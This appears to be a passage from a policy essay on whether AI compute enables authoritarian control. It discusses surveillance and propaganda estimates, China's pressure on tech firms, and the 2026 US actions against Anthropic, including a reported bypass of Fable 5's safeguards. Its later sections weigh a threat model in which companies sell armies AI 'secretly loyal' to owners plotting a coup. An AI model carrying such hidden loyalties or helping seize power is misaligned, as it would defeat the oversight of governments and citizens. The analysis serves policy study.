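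In these cases, the damage came mostly from connecting many databases and from weak rules about using them, neither of which requires a large data centre. But the study can't rule out that better AI would add to the damage. The researchers chose six systems with enough public information in English, and left the features that might have prevented abuse for later work. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, adds that secrecy left gaps in the evidence, and that the researchers could learn more about the technology in Xinjiang than about a private American network of licence-plate cameras.

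### Persuading people

Writing takes more computing power than reading, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses the chip less efficiently. If it uses 5% of an H100's rated speed, the 30-billion-parameter model would need about 700 chips to write 1,000 tokens of personal propaganda a day for each of the 50 million people.

More chips could produce more propaganda, but it is much less clear that people would believe it. Carrozza and colleagues point out that autocracies also depend on trust, whether in an ideology, a ruling party or the regime's willingness to carry out its threats. If AI makes people doubt everything they read, they may start to doubt the government's messages too, and more computing power can't make a discredited government believable.

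### Replacing officials and police

A ruler could replace some of his enforcers without robots. *AI-tocracy* reports that local police hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. A government can also use a database to cancel a dissident's train ticket or block her from paying for a taxi, without sending a police officer and with almost no computing power.

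In 2025, Lenovo introduced a system that lets AI agents both suggest and carry out decisions about running a city. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities to use it. Weber says people still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions, but expects their role to shrink.

Replacing whole ministries would take far more hardware. Suppose an AI official runs on a model with 300 billion active parameters and writes 50 tokens a second, most of them its own reasoning. At 5% efficiency, it would occupy 0.6 of an H100 while it worked. A million such officials working eight hours a day, spread evenly around the clock, would need 200,000 H100s. That is more than twice Horinger's present capacity and 400 times what it takes to read everything the country writes. Forethought's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain implies a very wide range of requirements, and 200,000 H100s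 is near the bottom of it.

Replacing only 50,000 distrusted officials in the interior ministry would take 10,000 chips. The ruler would also need AI that could do the work reliably and someone to notice its mistakes.

Police on the street are harder to replace. In March 2025, police in the Binjiang district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones and four-legged robots. In October 2025, when Weber was writing, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour and give people directions but weren't allowed to arrest anyone. The police described them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expects robots to arrest dissidents eventually. For now, he agrees with the political scientist Minxin Pei that the regime depends on police officers and millions of informers, and that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door.

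Even a large increase in surveillance doesn't solve this problem. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for breakfast. The authorities had weeks to follow the rides with cameras and drones, but the size of the crowds still shocked them.

If each robot carried as much computing power as an H100, 100,000 robots would need slightly more computing power than Horinger has. The robots themselves would probably be a bigger obstacle than their chips. Forethought cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour for a robot, or $36,000 for 2,000 hours of work, which is more than many autocracies pay a police officer. Mass production might reduce the robot's cost to $2,000 for the same hours. Robots would also have to control an angry crowd, and none of the evidence from China comes close to showing that they can.

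### What a shortage of chips could stop

Foreign suppliers can't realistically withhold enough chips to stop a government from reading messages, recognising faces or producing propaganda. About 760 H100s would be enough to read everything 76 million people write, and Chinese companies can use that many in a foreign data centre without triggering the November licence rule. The UAE, with around 11 million people, would need about 110.

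A shortage of computing power could limit how much video a large model examines and how quickly. The police would then have to choose which cameras to search, and would presumably start with those in squares and stations where crowds gather. The shortage would therefore protect known dissidents less than people the government had no particular reason to watch.

Chips matter most for replacing workers across the economy, which would free a ruler from depending on his people's taxes. At the rate assumed for officials, replacing 10 million office workers would take 2 million H100s, a tenth of the AI computing power that chip sellers had delivered by late 2025. Few rulers could get that many without American approval. But if efficiency improved threefold each year, the same work would take about 74,000 chips after three years, fewer than Horinger has now.

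## Whether private owners of compute check a ruler or serve one

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of China's leading models. Such owners could be a rival centre of power, because a ruler who needs their machines and engineers has to bargain with them. According to *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, authoritarian leaders who rely on a major industry's support have to keep a delicate balance, and this dependence can bring down a regime. But so few owners may also be easier for a ruler to control, because he can threaten or reward each chief executive individually.

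Long before today's AI, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek argued that free markets limit a government's power to repress, because people who get jobs and credit from private owners rather than the state are freer to oppose it. But the political scientist José Kaire reports in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that about half of all autocracies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, became more repressive after opening their economies.

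Kaire argues that a new business class threatens the party officials and military officers who already share power. If these insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler has to reassure them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for example, turned on opposition groups they had long tolerated. So new private owners can threaten the old elite and still leave ordinary people worse off.

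### Private owners of oil

Research on oil only partly answers this question. During the period when foreign companies took most of the oil profits, oil had no visible effect on democratisation, so private foreign owners seem neither to have helped autocrats stay in power nor to have weakened them. Those oil companies are the closest parallel to American cloud companies in the Gulf.

Chinese AI companies are more like private domestic oil companies, which were rare in autocracies. The best-known case is Yukos, one of Russia's largest oil producers. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gave money to opposition parties. His wealth made him a rival to Vladimir Putin but did not protect him from the police and courts. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the state-owned company Rosneft later acquired most of Yukos's assets.

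The same method would be riskier for a ruler taking over an AI company. Oil wells keep producing under new management, but much of an AI company's value is in what its researchers know, so the ruler would have to keep them from leaving the country.

### How China disciplines its technology companies

In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. Regulators had real reasons to worry about Ant's lending and Alibaba's dominance, so the campaign wasn't only political. But other founders could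 see what might happen if they criticised the government. By February 2025 the government wanted entrepreneurs' help with technology, and Xi Jinping invited Ma and others to a televised meeting.

Beijing has since begun requiring some AI founders, researchers and executives to get official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State companies had long kept their senior executives' passports, but extending such controls to private firms was unusual. After Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the $2 billion deal and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

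By September 2026, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The government's stated concern is technology leaking abroad, not disloyal executives, but the restrictions still take away an owner's best bargaining tool, the threat to leave. They also put Beijing at risk of losing ambitious engineers, who may emigrate before they become important enough for the government to stop them.

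The Communist Party also tightened its control over technology policy in 2023 by setting up the Central Science and Technology Commission to determine national strategy and concentrate the country's resources (South China Morning Post, *China's Communist Party to take science and tech reins*). The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) concludes that this increased the regime's control over science and technology.

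### A new base of support for Xi?

Kaire thinks AI could change the balance of power at the top of China's regime, because new sources of wealth give a leader the chance to bring in new allies and weaken the established elite. One of Xi's closest allies runs the commission, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who get rich this way owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support, which would give him more freedom in dealing with older elites. Kaire says nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

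If Kaire is right, AI companies could help Xi against regime insiders, usually an autocrat's most dangerous rivals, without replacing any soldiers or police officers. AI executives can give a leader money, technology and prestige. But they don't command troops or run provinces, so they would be little help against a general who wanted to remove the leader.

The commission is weaker evidence than it looks. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. When his role became public in 2024, William Zheng of the South China Morning Post read it as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to China Daily's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Xi can delegate to a close ally without losing control. But Ding belongs to the party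 elite that the AI companies are supposed to offset. If the companies depend on the commission, they may end up loyal to the party and whoever leads it next.

Kaire's broader theory also allows for a worse outcome. If the old elite is still strong and sees AI entrepreneurs as a threat, Xi might have to reassure it with more repression. AI wealth could free him from the old elite or make him more careful to please it, depending on how strong that elite is, which outsiders can't easily measure.

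Researchers could test Kaire's idea by looking at who gets promoted. If AI executives or officials with careers in the industry started to receive senior party posts at the expense of older factions, that would support it. Subsidies and contracts alone wouldn't support it, because a government that only wanted better AI would also give those out.

### An American company that refused

In February 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to agree not to use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which the company considered too unreliable. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

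The punishment did limited harm to Anthropic. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the announcement. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two supply-chain designations and the order to contractors, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

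This is the best evidence that a private owner can resist an American government. Anthropic had other customers and could go to court, while Ma had no comparable protection. But when one supplier refuses, a government can turn to its competitors. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems, and OpenAI made its own deal.

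### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government secured compliance much faster in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same class of model with fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

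The stated reason was national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In the letter, he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

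Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. That made retaliation a plausible motive, but it doesn't mean the security concern was invented.

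Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export licensing agency (BIS), told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

The trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so it can come under pressure from the cloud companies as well as from the government. Kessler wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

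The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

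### Did the government have the power to do this?

BIS often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a regulation about military intelligence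 users in certain countries, but applied its order to everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident.

The government could argue that giving foreigners access to a model amounts to handing over technology, because they can copy its abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on giving technology to foreigners don't cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible for the model's parameters, and arguably for dangerous answers, but doubts that it covers all remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

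The order influenced other companies whether or not it was legal. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Conner had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the president had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from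 Congress. The think tank leans left and frequently criticizes Trump, but Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

In February the government tried and failed to make a company drop its limits on military use. In June it stopped the same company from offering its models. A ruler who wants AI to watch or replace people needs the companies to work for him, and the June order is weak evidence that an American president could force them to. It is stronger evidence that he could reward cooperative companies by approving their models sooner.

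### Could a company's leader take power?

If governments can't easily command the private owners of compute, those owners might become more powerful than the governments. For instance, they could sell armies AI that is secretly loyal to the owners, a risk Forethought describes.

For now, the June episode suggests that a company's leader has little chance in an open conflict with the state. Anthropic took its best models offline within hours of receiving a letter. It could resist only through lobbying and the courts.

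But governments are becoming more dependent on these companies. The military and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. If the same models also controlled weapons or ran whole departments, replacing them could take much longer, and the supplier would have more power in the meantime. A secret loyalty would be more dangerous than open refusal, because the government wouldn't know it needed to replace anything.

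### Several suppliers

One remedy is for a government to buy AI from several independent companies. This protects it against a disloyal supplier, but also makes it easier to find one that will carry out an abusive order. Suppose the companies decide independently, each would refuse such an order half the time, and each has a 2% chance of having a leader who plans to seize power. These figures are invented.

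| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one accepts an abusive order | Chance that at least one has a disloyal leader | Chance that most have disloyal leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.008% |

Having more suppliers makes a coup by company leaders far less likely if a plotter needs most of the army's AI, but more likely if one supplier is enough. Forethought thinks control of 10% of an automated army could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and each of five equal suppliers would provide 20%. Adding suppliers therefore reduces the risk only if the other suppliers' systems would step in to stop the coup.

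Real companies also influence one another. Conner is certain that OpenAI noticed how the government had treated Anthropic, so once one company has suffered for refusing, the next may be less willing to refuse.

Splitting up the chips would slow development too. If a country divided a single project's compute equally among three companies, each would have about as much as the project had a year earlier, because the leading developers' compute has been roughly tripling every year. All three would run many of the same experiments, and spies would have three targets instead of one.

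### Shared access

Another remedy is to give courts, legislators and opposition parties AI as good as the president's. Conner warns that under the secret framework, the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and give it new models before an election, while withholding them from the Democratic National Committee. A rule that both parties get access on the same day would prevent that.

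The computing power would cost little. If an AI official occupies 0.6 of an H100 while working, as assumed earlier, 10,000 AI assistants for legislators and courts working around the clock would need 6,000 H100s. Renting those chips at $3 per hour each would cost about $160 million a year.

The larger drawback is the risk of misuse. When more people can use a powerful model, someone is more likely to get around its safeguards, which the government said in June was its fear. Restricting access to trusted users reduces that danger, but if the president chooses those users, he can leave out his opponents. Even with equal access to a model, the opposition would still have fewer chips than the government and no police force.

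### Outside oversight

An outside body could inspect the companies' models and check who gives their systems orders. Inspection takes time, skilled staff and access to trade secrets. Under Trump's June executive order on AI, companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the leaders, so a month's delay could shrink a company's lead over them in the market by a quarter.

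The inspectors could also become another tool of the ruler. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, because the next president could undo safeguards this one adopted by decree.

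Even with a good law, courts may be too slow to help. In Anthropic's case over the supply-chain designation, the judge took 17 days to issue a temporary block and over five months to reach a final decision. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. A president could suspend a company's model just before an election and lift the order before a court had ruled. Congress could make such orders expire within days unless a judge approved them. But the judge would then have to assess a technical threat quickly, and a mistake could put a dangerous model back online.
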